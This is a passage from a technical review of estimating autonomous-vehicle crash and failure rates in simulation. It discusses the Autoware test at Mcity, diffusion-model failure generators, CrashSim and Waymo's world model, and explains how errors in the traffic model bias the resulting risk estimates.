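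The system under test was Autoware.Universe, open-source software designed to drive without human supervision within set conditions, which here were town roads with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and dry weather. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a fixed route, each with different traffic, and each lap ended when it crashed or finished. The estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. Liu and colleagues put this at about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers, which is 3.00 per million miles in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021.

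Two differences bias the comparison in opposite directions. In the simulation, Autoware's crashes include contacts at a speed difference of less than 5 mph, and many such bumps between human drivers are never reported to the police, which would make Autoware look worse than it is. However, Autoware received the exact positions of all other road users instead of detecting them with its sensors, and detection errors would have added crashes. Neither effect is likely to account for a factor of 1,000, so the conclusion that Autoware drove much worse than people in this simulated town seems sound.

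The test also found specific faults in Autoware, which are useful to know about whether or not the crash rate is right. In one small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around an entering car and then got stuck, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in an intersection on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through.

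There is less evidence for the simulated traffic here than in the roundabout study, where ordinary traffic was the part with the best evidence. The simulated people crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to Michigan's 3.00, and the types of crash were similar to those in Ann Arbor. Liu and colleagues say that the close crash rates confirm the fidelity of their traffic. But they had fitted the error probabilities to crash records, so the agreement again shows mainly that the fitting worked. Nobody has checked the density and speed of the simulated traffic, or the waiting times at lights, against real traffic, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that "we do not have real-world data for direct comparison".

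Mcity is a closed test facility, so it has no crash record to match. The researchers used Michigan's crash rate instead, which may be too low for Mcity's roads. The Ann Arbor roundabout has about 195 crashes per million miles driven in it, 65 times Michigan's rate. A real town that, like Mcity, had six signalised intersections and three roundabouts in a small area would probably also have more crashes per mile than the state as a whole.

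*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, May 2025) had already reported the same crash rate, also from about 3,500 laps. The later version differs in the other half of the assessment, the Behavioral Competency Test, which puts the car through set situations such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing. Autoware passed 6 of 14 competencies in both versions, but four individual verdicts differ. It collided with a right-turning vehicle in 39 of 72 cases in the earlier version and in about 3% of cases in the later one. The crash rate may therefore describe older software, or an older test set-up, than the competency results published with it.

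Liu and colleagues attach a 95% confidence level to a passed competency, but they assume that if the car passes one case, similar cases contain no hidden failures. The fault in the small roundabout, which appeared only when two cars were in a particular relative position, is the kind of failure this assumption rules out.

### Different traffic with the same crash rate

Even if a traffic model matched recorded crashes perfectly, the crash rate of an autonomous car would remain uncertain. Most crashes happen when one driver makes a dangerous mistake and the other fails to avoid the consequences. Crash records contain only the mistakes that ended in a crash. The following two imaginary traffic models both match Michigan's rate.

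| | Traffic A | Traffic B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes per million miles | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share that other people fail to avoid | 30% | 0.3% |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3 | 3 |
| Share that the tested car fails to avoid | 50% | 50% |
| Crashes of the tested car per million miles | 5 | 500 |

The tested car is a little worse than a human driver in traffic A but more than 100 times worse in traffic B. Calibrating to crash rates can't distinguish the two traffic models, and matching the types of crash doesn't help, because the same ambiguity exists for each type.

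Autoware's result depends on how often the surrounding drivers make mistakes. It crashed about 3,000 times per million miles. If those drivers' mistakes caused most of the crashes, they must have made at least 3,000 such mistakes per million miles, and simulated people in similar traffic must have avoided crashing after all but about one in 1,000 of them. The crash records contain no evidence that real drivers make mistakes this often or avoid so many of the resulting crashes, though they may. Autoware may also have caused some of the crashes itself, for example by stopping unexpectedly, and those depend less on how often other drivers make mistakes.

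One of Autoware's faults is that, when it has the right of way in a roundabout, it does not slow down for a car that is about to push in, and reacts only once the car is in its path. This led to several crashes. How often it would happen on a real road is uncertain, because that depends on how often people push in and how many of them would brake at the last moment after realising that the other car was not going to yield. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people might also treat autonomous cars differently.

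Data on near misses could settle much of the question, since they are common enough to count and traffic B has about 140 times as many as traffic A. The post-encroachment times from the Ann Arbor roundabout are data of this kind, so they are stronger evidence than the agreement on the crash rate. A similar comparison for the roads and intersections of the simulated Mcity would be better evidence about the rate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles than a closer match to Michigan's total.

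Liu and colleagues also put Autoware in a real car, a Lincoln MKZ, and drove it around the physical Mcity among simulated vehicles. The car crashed in a variety of ways, as in the simulation. This tested the car's real steering and braking, though the car again received exact positions. The traffic came from the same model, so the crashes are not evidence that the traffic is realistic.

The only commercial system in the study was a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software. It did not take the Driving Intelligence Test, so the study gives no crash rate for it. It faced two situations from the competency test, a turning car and a child crossing the road, with dummies on low robotic platforms in place of both. It passed all ten cases, but ten are too few to establish a low failure rate.

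## Diffusion models and crash records: generating dangerous scenarios directly

The 2021 Michigan study made traffic adversarial by changing a few manoeuvres and recorded the likelihood ratio of each change, which lets a tester calculate a crash rate. Many newer methods do not record these ratios. Researchers train a generative model to produce crashes and near-crashes, then judge it by how many it produces, how varied they are and how real they look. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies that use generative models to test driving software. The main uses it lists are generating, transforming, reconstructing, augmenting and interpreting scenarios, not estimating a failure probability.

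### What a failure rate requires

Even a perfect generator of failures cannot show how often they happen. Suppose an autopilot fails only in strong crosswinds, which occur during one landing in 1,000 at one airport and one in 100,000 at another. If strong crosswinds are alike at both airports, the generator would produce the same scenarios for both, although the failure probabilities differ by a factor of 100.

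A tester could estimate the missing frequency with the likelihood ratios of importance sampling, using the generator's distribution as Q. To do this, the tester must calculate each scenario's density under P0 and under the generator, or at least the ratio of the two. Without this ratio, the tester can still find failures but can't weight them to estimate how often they occur.

Having both densities is still not enough if the generator misses a kind of failure. This happened with one sampler in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), on a test problem with three failure regions.

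### How diffusion models work

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into data. Training starts from an example x₀, such as a sequence of wind gusts, and mixes in a little noise K times:

xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) · xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ · εₖ,

where βₖ sets the amount of noise at step k and εₖ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. If β is 0.02 at every step, the example shrinks to 13% of its original size after 200 steps and to 2% after 400, and the rest is noise. A neural network learns to undo these steps one at a time. To generate something new, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network K times, usually adding a little fresh noise at each step.

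The normalizing flow in the OpenPilot study provided the density of every scenario it generated. A diffusion model has no simple formula for this density, because countless sequences of random steps can end in the same scenario and the density combines all of them. Calculating it is possible but takes far more computation than drawing a sample.

### Disturbances that make a system fail

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances, such as errors in a sensor's readings at each moment of a flight. The researchers chose P0, a distribution over these disturbances, by hand. The model also takes a target safety score as input, so after training they can request disturbances that should lead to that score.

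1. Draw 10,000 disturbances from P0, simulate them and record their safety scores.
2. Find the score that the most dangerous half of the runs fall at or below. This becomes the current threshold, or the failure threshold does if the score is already lower.
3. Train the diffusion model on the disturbances collected so far, each paired with its score. From the second round on, leave out those that scored above the previous threshold.
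4. Generate 10,000 new disturbances, with target scores spread evenly between the current threshold and the failure threshold. Simulate them, add them to the collection and return to step 2 until the current threshold reaches the failure threshold.

Early in training, the model has few or no failures to learn from, so requesting only failures could produce poor samples. Using a range of target scores lets the model approach failures gradually. On a two-variable test problem, it needed four rounds on average with target scores and eight without.

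The researchers tested the method on this toy problem, a pendulum, a driving program at an intersection, a lunar lander and an F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. The F-16 starts 600 feet up, rolled to one side with its nose 30 degrees down, and has to recover despite errors in six sensor readings. The researchers compared the diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which used a mixture of two normal distributions, and with adaptive stress testing, which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the disturbances. The table gives averages over five repeats for the two largest problems.

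| | Lunar lander | F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per scenario | 400 | 1,200 |
| Failure probability, from naive Monte Carlo | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| **Share of generated scenarios that fail** | | |
| Diffusion model | 67% | 69% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 41% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | 42% |
| **Coverage of the true failures** | | |
| Diffusion model | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 0.03 | 0.002 |
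| Cross-entropy method | – | 0.34 |

Coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated scenario close by. With the settings used here, a perfect generator would score about 0.97, because some true failures would, by chance, have no generated scenario nearby. The diffusion model reaches this level on the F-16 but misses part of the failure distribution on the lander. Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail more often than the other methods did, but in nearly the same way every time.

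Naive Monte Carlo took two billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor, to collect about 1,100 failures of the lander. The diffusion model needed 100,000 simulations, and the same number of naive runs would most likely contain no failures.

But the failure probabilities in the table come from the naive runs. (The paper's value for the toy problem, 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, is ten times the exact value and probably a misprint.) As published, the method finds failures but doesn't estimate how often they occur. Delecki and colleagues know the density under P0, since they chose it, but they don't calculate the density under the diffusion model and mention only that such models could provide it.

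A tester could turn it into an estimator by weighting the whole sequence of denoising steps instead of the finished scenario. Each step is a draw from a normal distribution, so its density is easy to calculate. The weight of a failing scenario would be

P0(x₀) · q(x₁, …, x_K | x₀) / p(x₀, x₁, …, x_K),

where p is the density of the path by which the model turned noise into x₀, and q is the density of the same path when noise is added to x₀. The average weight, counting safe scenarios as zero, equals the failure probability. But small deviations would compound, as they do over a long simulated run. With a relative variance of 1% at each of 1,000 independent steps, the whole weight would have a relative variance of about 21,000.

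The generated failures are useful even without an estimate of how often they occur. For the lander, they fall into two groups. In both, the sensor errors lean to one side throughout the descent and make the craft drift. If P0 draws each error independently, as it appears to, such one-sided errors almost never occur. But a badly calibrated sensor could produce them on every flight, so an engineer would want to fix the problem whatever its estimated probability.

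### Tilting a diffusion model towards failure

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, avoid the problem of the missing density, at least in theory. Their diffusion model generates an input together with the system's response, so it can propose likely failures without running the simulator. A second model, trained on real simulations, gives each proposal a score S, which here is high when the scenario is dangerous. Sampling then follows the tilted density

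p(x) · exp(βS(x)) / Z,

where p is the diffusion model's original density, β sets the strength of the tilt and Z makes the total probability 1. Neural bridge sampling tilts P0 in much the same way. If we divide the original density by the tilted one, p(x) cancels and leaves Z · exp(−βS(x)). The tester needs only this ratio, and can estimate Z by drawing from the original model.

Suppose one scenario in 1,000 fails and scores 1, and all the others score 0. With β = 6.9, about half of the tilted scenarios fail. Z is 2.0, so each failure has a weight of 0.002. Averaging these weights over all the tilted scenarios, with non-failures counted as 0, gives 0.001, the correct failure probability.

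However, this is the failure probability under the diffusion model, which equals the one under P0 only if the model is accurate. Khandait and colleagues point out that their model need not represent the tested system faithfully. That is fine for finding failures, since a simulation can confirm or reject every proposal. But simulating the proposals can't correct an estimate if the model makes some failures too rare or too common. In practice, guided diffusion also follows the tilted density only approximately, which would make the weights slightly wrong.

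The paper applies the method to falsification, where it doesn't matter how often a failure would occur. One of its benchmarks specifies that a tractor with a trailer never reaches its goal, so a successful manoeuvre counts as a "failure".

### CrashSim: real crashes as a guide

Methods that reward any collision often produce simulated drivers who accelerate into the tested car, although people usually brake before they crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CrashSim, which bases its generated crashes on real ones.

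1. Start with a scene from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recordings of city driving, each 20 seconds long.
2. Give GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images and text, an overhead picture of the scene, a description of it and American statistics on types of crash. It selects a vehicle that could plausibly endanger the tested car and predicts what that vehicle might do.
3. Search a library of real crashes and near-crashes for the closest match, first by type of interaction, then by event, and finally by how the vehicles were moving over two seconds.
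4. Take the matched vehicle's next six seconds as a series of distances travelled and changes of direction, and apply them from the selected vehicle's position in the new scene.
5. Generate the movements of all surrounding vehicles with a diffusion model trained on nuScenes. In the last few denoising steps, push the selected vehicle towards the copied path, the copied timing of its reactions and a collision.
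6. Repeat this several times for each scene and keep the result that best meets these aims.

The library comes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The library makes the generated crashes more realistic. In real crashes, the driver's emergency response takes up 32% of the sequence that Peng and colleagues analyse, compared with 22% in CrashSim and 12% in CrashSim without the library. GPT-4o mainly improves the mix of crash types. About 9% of the generated crashes would have to change type to match the real proportions, compared with 28% without GPT-4o.

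The researchers used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five driving programs on it. The dangerous scenes separated the programs much more clearly than the ordinary scenes did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst programs was 0.58 in nuCrash and 0.08 in the ordinary scenes. But CrashSim built each scenario around the recorded car's path, so a program that drives differently may avoid the danger or meet a different one.

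CrashSim provides neither of the densities needed for a risk estimate. Peng and colleagues don't define a P0 whose density can be calculated for a whole scene. GPT-4o's choice, the library search, the pushes during denoising and the selection of the best result all change how likely a scenario is to appear, and the method doesn't track these changes. NeuralNDE also matches a crash rate, but matching the mix of crash types alone can't replace the missing densities, because the mix would be the same whether people crashed once in 500,000 miles or once in five million.

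A tester could try to take the frequency from other data. American drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles. If nuCrash were a fair sample of those crashes and a driving program crashed in a fifth of its scenarios, this would suggest one crash per 2.6 million miles. But the calculation covers only situations in which people crashed, so at best it gives a lower limit on the program's crash rate. OpenPilot's simulated crash in low sun could have begun in traffic that most people would have handled safely, and a library of human crashes may contain nothing like it.

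### "Human crash data" without recorded crashes

*Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also aims to learn from human crashes, but the crashes in its experiments are synthetic. For the highway, the researchers took cars changing lanes in highD, a set of recordings of German motorways, and combined each car with vehicles recorded near the same place at other times so that they collided. For an intersection, they ran a learned traffic model until road users hit each other. Each method supplied 7,000 dangerous states for each of three types of crash. The researchers leave realistic accident data to future work.

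A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, learned to describe each of these states with five numbers, and the three types of crash form separate clusters in that description. To cause a particular type of crash, the software changes the traffic model's weights in 30 small steps until the predicted positions of the two vehicles resemble those in the chosen cluster.

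In 1,000 highway runs aimed at a left sideswipe, 20% ended in any collision and 14.7% in the intended one. The rates were 1.7% and 1.2% for a simpler baseline, which picks the most dangerous of the model's existing predictions. For front impacts, the method did worse than the baseline, producing the intended crash in 0.6% of runs compared with the baseline's 1.6%.

This method comes closer than CrashSim to estimating risk, even though its crashes are less real. The traffic model describes each vehicle's next movements with a mixture of normal distributions. If the simulator draws movements at random from that mixture, a tester could calculate the density of each movement before and after the change of weights. Multiplying the ratios of these densities over a run would give the likelihood ratio needed to estimate how often the tested car crashes in the unchanged traffic. Shuo Feng, the paper's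 corresponding author, used such ratios as first author of the 2021 Michigan study. Lu and colleagues report only collision rates in the altered traffic, which are not failure probabilities.

### Requesting a scenario by its rarity

In *How corner is a corner case?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison let the user specify how unusual a generated scenario should be. They measure danger by post-encroachment time, the near-miss measure from the Ann Arbor roundabout study, and take the smallest time gap between the tested car and any other vehicle over the next seven seconds.

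The same value can be unusual in one situation and normal in another. In recorded scenes with three to five vehicles, 32% of futures contained a gap of one second or less, compared with 61% in scenes with nine or more vehicles. A one-second gap is therefore more dangerous than 68% of futures in light traffic but only 39% in dense traffic, so its percentiles are 0.68 and 0.39.

A neural network takes the last second of traffic and predicts the distribution of possible gaps. Each recording contains only one future, so the network learns the distribution by combining many similar scenes. If a tester requests percentile 0.9, the software finds the gap that only a tenth of the predicted futures fall below. A diffusion model then generates the traffic in 50 denoising steps, and during the last 15 the software moves the vehicles until the smallest gap is close to the target.

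The researchers made 1,440 requests, and 1,422 of the generated scenarios were within 0.05 of the requested percentile. Without the adjustments during denoising, only 25% were. Three existing traffic generators that received no request met that tolerance 13–16% of the time, not far above the roughly 10% expected by chance. The success rate measures how well the method reaches its target percentile, and that target is only as accurate as the predicted distribution.

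A tester could estimate a failure rate without either density by running the driving program on futures generated at percentiles 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and averaging the failure rates. The five rates get equal weight because each fifth of the percentile scale contains, by definition, a fifth of natural futures. Liu and colleagues suggest this as an extension, provided that the generated futures at each percentile behave like natural futures at that percentile.

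Their results allow a rough check of the condition. They tested a simple rule-based driving program in 96 scenes, with the recorded traffic and with traffic generated at each of the five percentiles. If the condition held, the average result over the five percentiles should match the result with recorded traffic.

| Share of runs with… | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Average | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
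| a gap below one second | 39.6% | 42.7% | 44.4% | 45.1% | 49.7% | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| hard braking | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| a collision from behind | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 14.6% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

The averages agree for short gaps, which are common, but are about two times too high for hard braking and three times too high for collisions. The 96 recorded scenes contain only three cases of hard braking and one collision, so chance could explain the difference. The collisions are also doubtful because the surrounding vehicles replay fixed paths and don't brake when the tested car slows down.

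Rare failures would require a much finer percentile scale. If the most dangerous 0.001% of futures cause all of a car's failures, those futures lie above percentile 0.99999. The highest percentile in these tests is 0.9, with a tolerance of 0.05. The researchers trained the predicted distribution on 9,913 recordings, which are too few to locate a threshold that only one in 100,000 futures exceeds.

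### Worlds made of camera and lidar data

All these methods generate movements or disturbances. Some learned world models also generate what a car's sensors would record, so a tester can run complete driving software inside them. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes how the company simulates its driving system this way. Waymo started with Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large collection of videos, and trained it further to produce matching camera images and lidar data.

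Engineers can control the car's actions, the positions and behaviour of other road users, and the weather or time of day. They can also describe a whole scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture. A simulation can begin with a real event, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way, and continue with generated data when the simulated car acts differently from the real one.

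Waymo says that its system drives billions of miles in virtual worlds and that simulating such cases creates a "more rigorous safety benchmark". The post gives no failure probability. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement also contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

An engineer who requests a scene in words does not learn its probability under P0. Even if Waymo could calculate the density of the generated images, that density would partly reflect how common such scenes are in the training videos, and people are more likely to film an elephant on the road than an ordinary drive to work.

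Waymo could estimate separately from the simulations how often its cars meet a danger, if they have met it before. By the time of the post, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Suppose they had met 200 wrong-way drivers, or about one per million miles, and the software crashed in 1% of simulated encounters. Wrong-way drivers would then cause about one crash per 100 million miles, provided the simulated encounters were typical of real ones. If its cars have never met an elephant, Waymo can conclude from the same mileage only that such encounters are rare, and it cannot use the simulations to estimate how rare.

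## What the estimates assume about the generative model

A failure rate estimated in simulation contains both sampling error and model error, which a formula can separate. Write P∗ for the true distribution over scenarios, A for the set of scenarios in which the system fails, and p̂ for the estimate. Then

p̂ − P∗(A) = [p̂ − P0(A)] + [P0(A) − P∗(A)].

The first bracket is the sampling error, which more runs or a better rare-event method will reduce. The second is the model error, which more runs leave unchanged because it does not contain p̂. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) splits the error in the same way but adds a third term, because the real failure rate that a tester compares with the simulated one is also estimated from a limited sample.

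Three papers on the risk-based framework acknowledge the model error. O'Kelly and colleagues write that pγ is "only meaningful insofar as" P0 can be estimated. Norden and colleagues warn that an inaccurate P0 causes "systemic biases", and they leave open how to build and validate it. Sinha and colleagues, who took P0 as given, add that a gap between P0 and reality could make people overconfident in the tested system. None of the three papers estimates how large the error might be.

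A small example shows how quickly it can grow. Suppose again that a scenario is a single number x, which describes how aggressively the car behind approaches. Under the model, x has a standard normal distribution, and the system fails when x is at least 4.265, which happens in 1 of every 100,000 runs on average. Real drivers vary slightly more, with a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, so the real failure rate is 5.3 per 100,000. Ten million naive runs of the model would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 failures per 100,000, and a billion runs would narrow it to about 0.98 to 1.02, but both intervals exclude the real rate.

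### Accuracy where failures occur

The size of the model error depends on the density ratio w(x), which is the density of a scenario under P∗ divided by its density under P0 (formally, w = dP∗/dP0). Multiplying and dividing by P0(x), as in importance sampling, gives

P∗(A) = Σ P∗(x) = Σ P0(x) · w(x) = P0(A) · E[w | A].

Both sums run over the failing scenarios, and E[w | A] is the average of w over failing scenarios drawn from P0. The true failure probability is therefore the failure probability under the model multiplied by E[w | A]. The values of w for safe scenarios don't appear in the formula, so a model can reproduce ordinary traffic almost perfectly and still give the wrong failure rate. It can also give the right rate despite large errors about light traffic.

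In the example, the model is nearly right for ordinary values of x and gets steadily worse towards the failures:

| x | Density ratio w(x) | Scenarios beyond x, model | Scenarios beyond x, reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 15.9% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 1.29 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.13% | 0.32% |
| 4.265 (failure begins) | 4.4 | 0.0010% | 0.0053% |

The average of w over the failing scenarios is 5.3. In importance sampling, the tester knows both P0 and Q and can therefore calculate the likelihood ratio P0/Q, but nobody can calculate w because P∗ is unknown.

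Training a generative model does little to correct this kind of error. Fitting by maximum likelihood makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P∗ to the model as small as possible, and that divergence is the average of ln w over real scenarios. For the two normal distributions it is

½(σ² − 1 − ln σ²) = ½(1.21 − 1 − 0.19) ≈ 0.01,

which is very small. Failing scenarios contribute less than 1% of it, because they make up only five in 100,000 real scenarios. A model can therefore be wrong about failures by a factor of five and lose almost nothing in its fit to the data.

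The data are also scarcest where accuracy matters most. On average, 0.26 of 5,000 recorded scenarios would lie in the failure region, so the recordings would most likely contain no failures. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that learned components fall short of safety standards partly because their statistical assumptions "discount rare events". The report is mainly about components such as vision systems, but a generative model trained to perform well on average has the same weakness.

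### Too little data and the wrong shape

If the true distribution really is normal, more recordings will correct the estimate in the example. The standard deviation estimated from n recordings has a relative error of about 1/√(2n), which is 10% for 50 recordings and 1% for 5,000. A 1% error in the standard deviation changes the estimated failure probability by about 20%, because the failures lie far out in the tail. Estimating the failure probability to within 10% would take about 18,000 recordings.

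Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, developed a way to measure this part of the error with the bootstrap, which creates many artificial data sets by drawing from the recorded one with replacement. The tester refits the model to each data set and sees how much the failure probability varies. Running new simulations for each refitted model would take too long, so Huang and colleagues reuse the original runs and reweight them by likelihood ratios.

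With 50 recordings in the example, the refitted standard deviations would mostly lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The corresponding failure probabilities run from about 0.005 to 19 in 100,000, a nearly 4,000-fold range. With 5,000 recordings, the range would narrow to between 0.7 and 1.4 in 100,000. A tester who reported only the simulation's own error bars would omit this uncertainty.

The bootstrap cannot reveal that the model has the wrong shape. Suppose that 999 drivers in 1,000 follow the standard normal distribution and the other is reckless, with a standard deviation of 3. The true failure probability is 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the reckless drivers cause nearly 90% of the failures. But a normal distribution fitted to unlimited recordings would have a standard deviation of 1.004 and give a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and every bootstrap data set would give almost the same estimate.

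To avoid assuming a shape, the tester would have to record scenarios in the failure region. A precision of 10% takes about 100 of them. If five in 100,000 recordings fall in that region, the tester would need roughly two million recordings, and collecting them would bring back much of the cost of road testing.

### Scenarios the model leaves out

The identity P∗(A) = P0(A) · E[w | A] holds only if P0 can produce every kind of failure that happens in reality. If N is the set of scenarios to which P0 gives probability zero, the full formula is

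P∗(A) = P0(A) · E[w | A] + P∗(A ∩ N).

Simulating scenarios from P0 provides no information about the last term. The OpenPilot study left out vehicles already standing in the lane, and the insulin study left out meals larger than any in its survey sample. If one real scenario in 20,000 contained a stopped lorry and the tested car always hit it, this would add 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability, nearly doubling the true rate in the example without changing the estimate.

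Importance sampling requires the same of Q, and a tester can ensure it by drawing some of the runs from P0. No equivalent precaution exists for P0, because no simulator can draw from P∗. An unbounded distribution, such as the normal, satisfies the condition formally, but if P0 makes a type of failure a million times too rare, no test of practical size will include it.

### The worst case within a given distance

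Sinha and colleagues suggest distributional robustness as one remedy. The tester considers every distribution within a certain distance of P0 and reports the highest failure probability among them.

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this worst case has a simple form. Write p for the model's failure probability and suppose we want to raise it to q while staying as close to P0 as possible. The best way is to multiply the probability of every failing scenario by q/p and that of every safe scenario by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The resulting divergence is

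q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The worst case is the q at which this equals the permitted divergence η. In the example, the true distribution has a divergence of just under 0.01, so η = 0.01 is enough to include it. With p = 10⁻⁵, this gives q = 2.3 × 10⁻³, more than 200 times the model's figure.

This is a valid upper bound, but it is about 43 times the true failure probability. The distribution that attains it makes every failing scenario 226 times as common as in the model and leaves the rest of traffic almost unchanged. The frequency of drivers relative to the model would therefore jump by a factor of about 226 between x = 4.26 and x = 4.27. No real population of drivers has a jump exactly where a particular piece of software begins to fail.

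The bound also depends only on p and η, so it always ranks two systems in the same order as P0 does. If a new version of the software reduced p tenfold, the bound would fall only from 2.3 × 10⁻³ to 1.6 × 10⁻³. For the bound to be twice the original p, η would have to be below four millionths. Even if a model has the right form, fitting k parameters to n recordings leaves an average divergence of about k/(2n). An η that small would therefore require about 130,000 recordings per parameter, or more than 50 million for the means of the 404 driver weights in the I-80 study.

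*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell and Dupuis, 2019) instead builds the set of alternatives to reflect a user-specified kind of change in the tail. It uses Rényi divergences, which depend on the average of a power of w rather than the average of its logarithm. Higher powers give more weight to scenarios whose probability the model greatly underestimates. In the example, limiting the average of the second or fourth power of w gives a tighter bound than limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In each row, the limit is just large enough to include the true distribution.

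| Limited quantity | Limit | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.01 | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Average of w² under P0 | 1.02 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Average of w⁴ under P0 | 1.24 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last bound is only about twice the true probability of 5.3 × 10⁻⁵. But I could set these limits only because the example specifies P∗.

 A tester with real data would have to estimate the average of w⁴, which depends heavily on the tail that the recordings barely reach.

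The National Academies list as an open question whether analysing a task can bound the distribution shift a system will encounter. Until someone answers it, the choice of η is a judgement. The bound is more useful in reverse, to find how large the model error can be before a safety claim is no longer guaranteed. If the requirement were at most one failure in 10,000 scenarios, the example system would be guaranteed to satisfy it only for divergences up to 0.00014, about a seventieth of the actual divergence. Birrell and Dupuis describe such bounds as a stress test of the model, which seems the right way to use them.

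### How people react to the tested system

The driver models come from recordings of people driving among other people. Drivers may behave differently around an autonomous car, for example by keeping their distance or by pushing in because they expect it to yield.

Small changes in behaviour can multiply. Suppose a crash happens only if the driver behind follows too closely, then looks away, then brakes late. If each step is 50% more likely around an autonomous car, w is 1.5³, or about 3.4. If each is a third less likely, w is about 0.3. Without recordings of people around such cars, a tester cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. A company with cars already on the road can collect these recordings, but only for its current software.

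The estimate also depends on how well other people avoid accidents. In the lecture *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025), a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, describes a pedestrian who sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The car stays the required two metres from the pedestrian, so its software registers no problem. In a simulation, a safety score based on distance would count this run as safe. If simulated pedestrians jump aside more reliably than real ones, the estimated failure rate will be too low. Dietterich proposes using causal models to work out whether the car would have violated the two-metre limit if the pedestrian had not moved.

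### Changing conditions

A failure probability applies to the conditions that P0 represents, and those conditions change. The I-80 recordings date from 2005. Zhao and colleagues cite new roads and roadworks as reasons the distribution of scenarios shifts over time. In a medical example from the National Academies, a system trained on images from a university hospital does worse at a hospital with more veterans or rural patients, because cases that were rare in training are common there.

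Known changes are easy to handle if the tester has divided the scenarios into types. Zhao and colleagues write the failure probability as

θ = Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ,

where θᵢ is the failure probability within type i and Opᵢ is the share of real scenarios that belong to that type. Suppose a car fails once in 2,000 scenarios in rain and once in 50,000 in dry weather. If it rains in 5% of scenarios, the overall rate is 4.4 in 100,000. In a town where it rains in 15% of them, the rate is 9.2 in 100,000. The tester can calculate this without new simulations, provided that rain in the second town is like rain in the first.

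Unforeseen changes are harder to deal with. For instance, the formally verified MountainCar controller failed in about one start in 60,000 once the car no longer started at rest. The National Academies describe roads and hospitals as "open worlds", where a system will encounter new kinds of vehicle or disease even within its intended conditions. They recommend continually detecting new things, collecting data on them and retraining the system. The same process could update P0.

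Sinha and colleagues also suggest anomaly detection, which could alert operators when a deployed system encounters something that P0 does not cover. But the detectors are learned components too. Dietterich describes an experiment with a network trained on six classes of images and tested on four others. The network's internal representation placed many of the new images among the known classes, so a detector that relied on that representation could not identify them as new. The National Academies add that any test of a detector assumes that the novelties in the test resemble future ones, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

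### Simulated sensors and physics

Even if P0 is perfect, the simulator may be wrong about which scenarios lead to failure. Suppose the simulated tyres grip too well, and the real car fails when x reaches 4.0 instead of 4.265. The true failure probability is then 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If P0 is also wrong, because the drivers' real standard deviation is 1.1, the true probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, 14 times the estimate. Norden and colleagues say that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic rendering or unrealistic models of people.

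Zhao and colleagues argue that a simulated failure that would never happen on the road may be tolerable, while a real hazard missing from the simulation could be catastrophic. But false failures can distort the estimated failure rate more than missed ones. Suppose the true rate is one failure in 100,000 scenarios. If the simulator misses half of the real failures, the estimate is half the true rate. If it instead wrongly fails one safe scenario in 10,000, the estimate is about 11 times the true rate.

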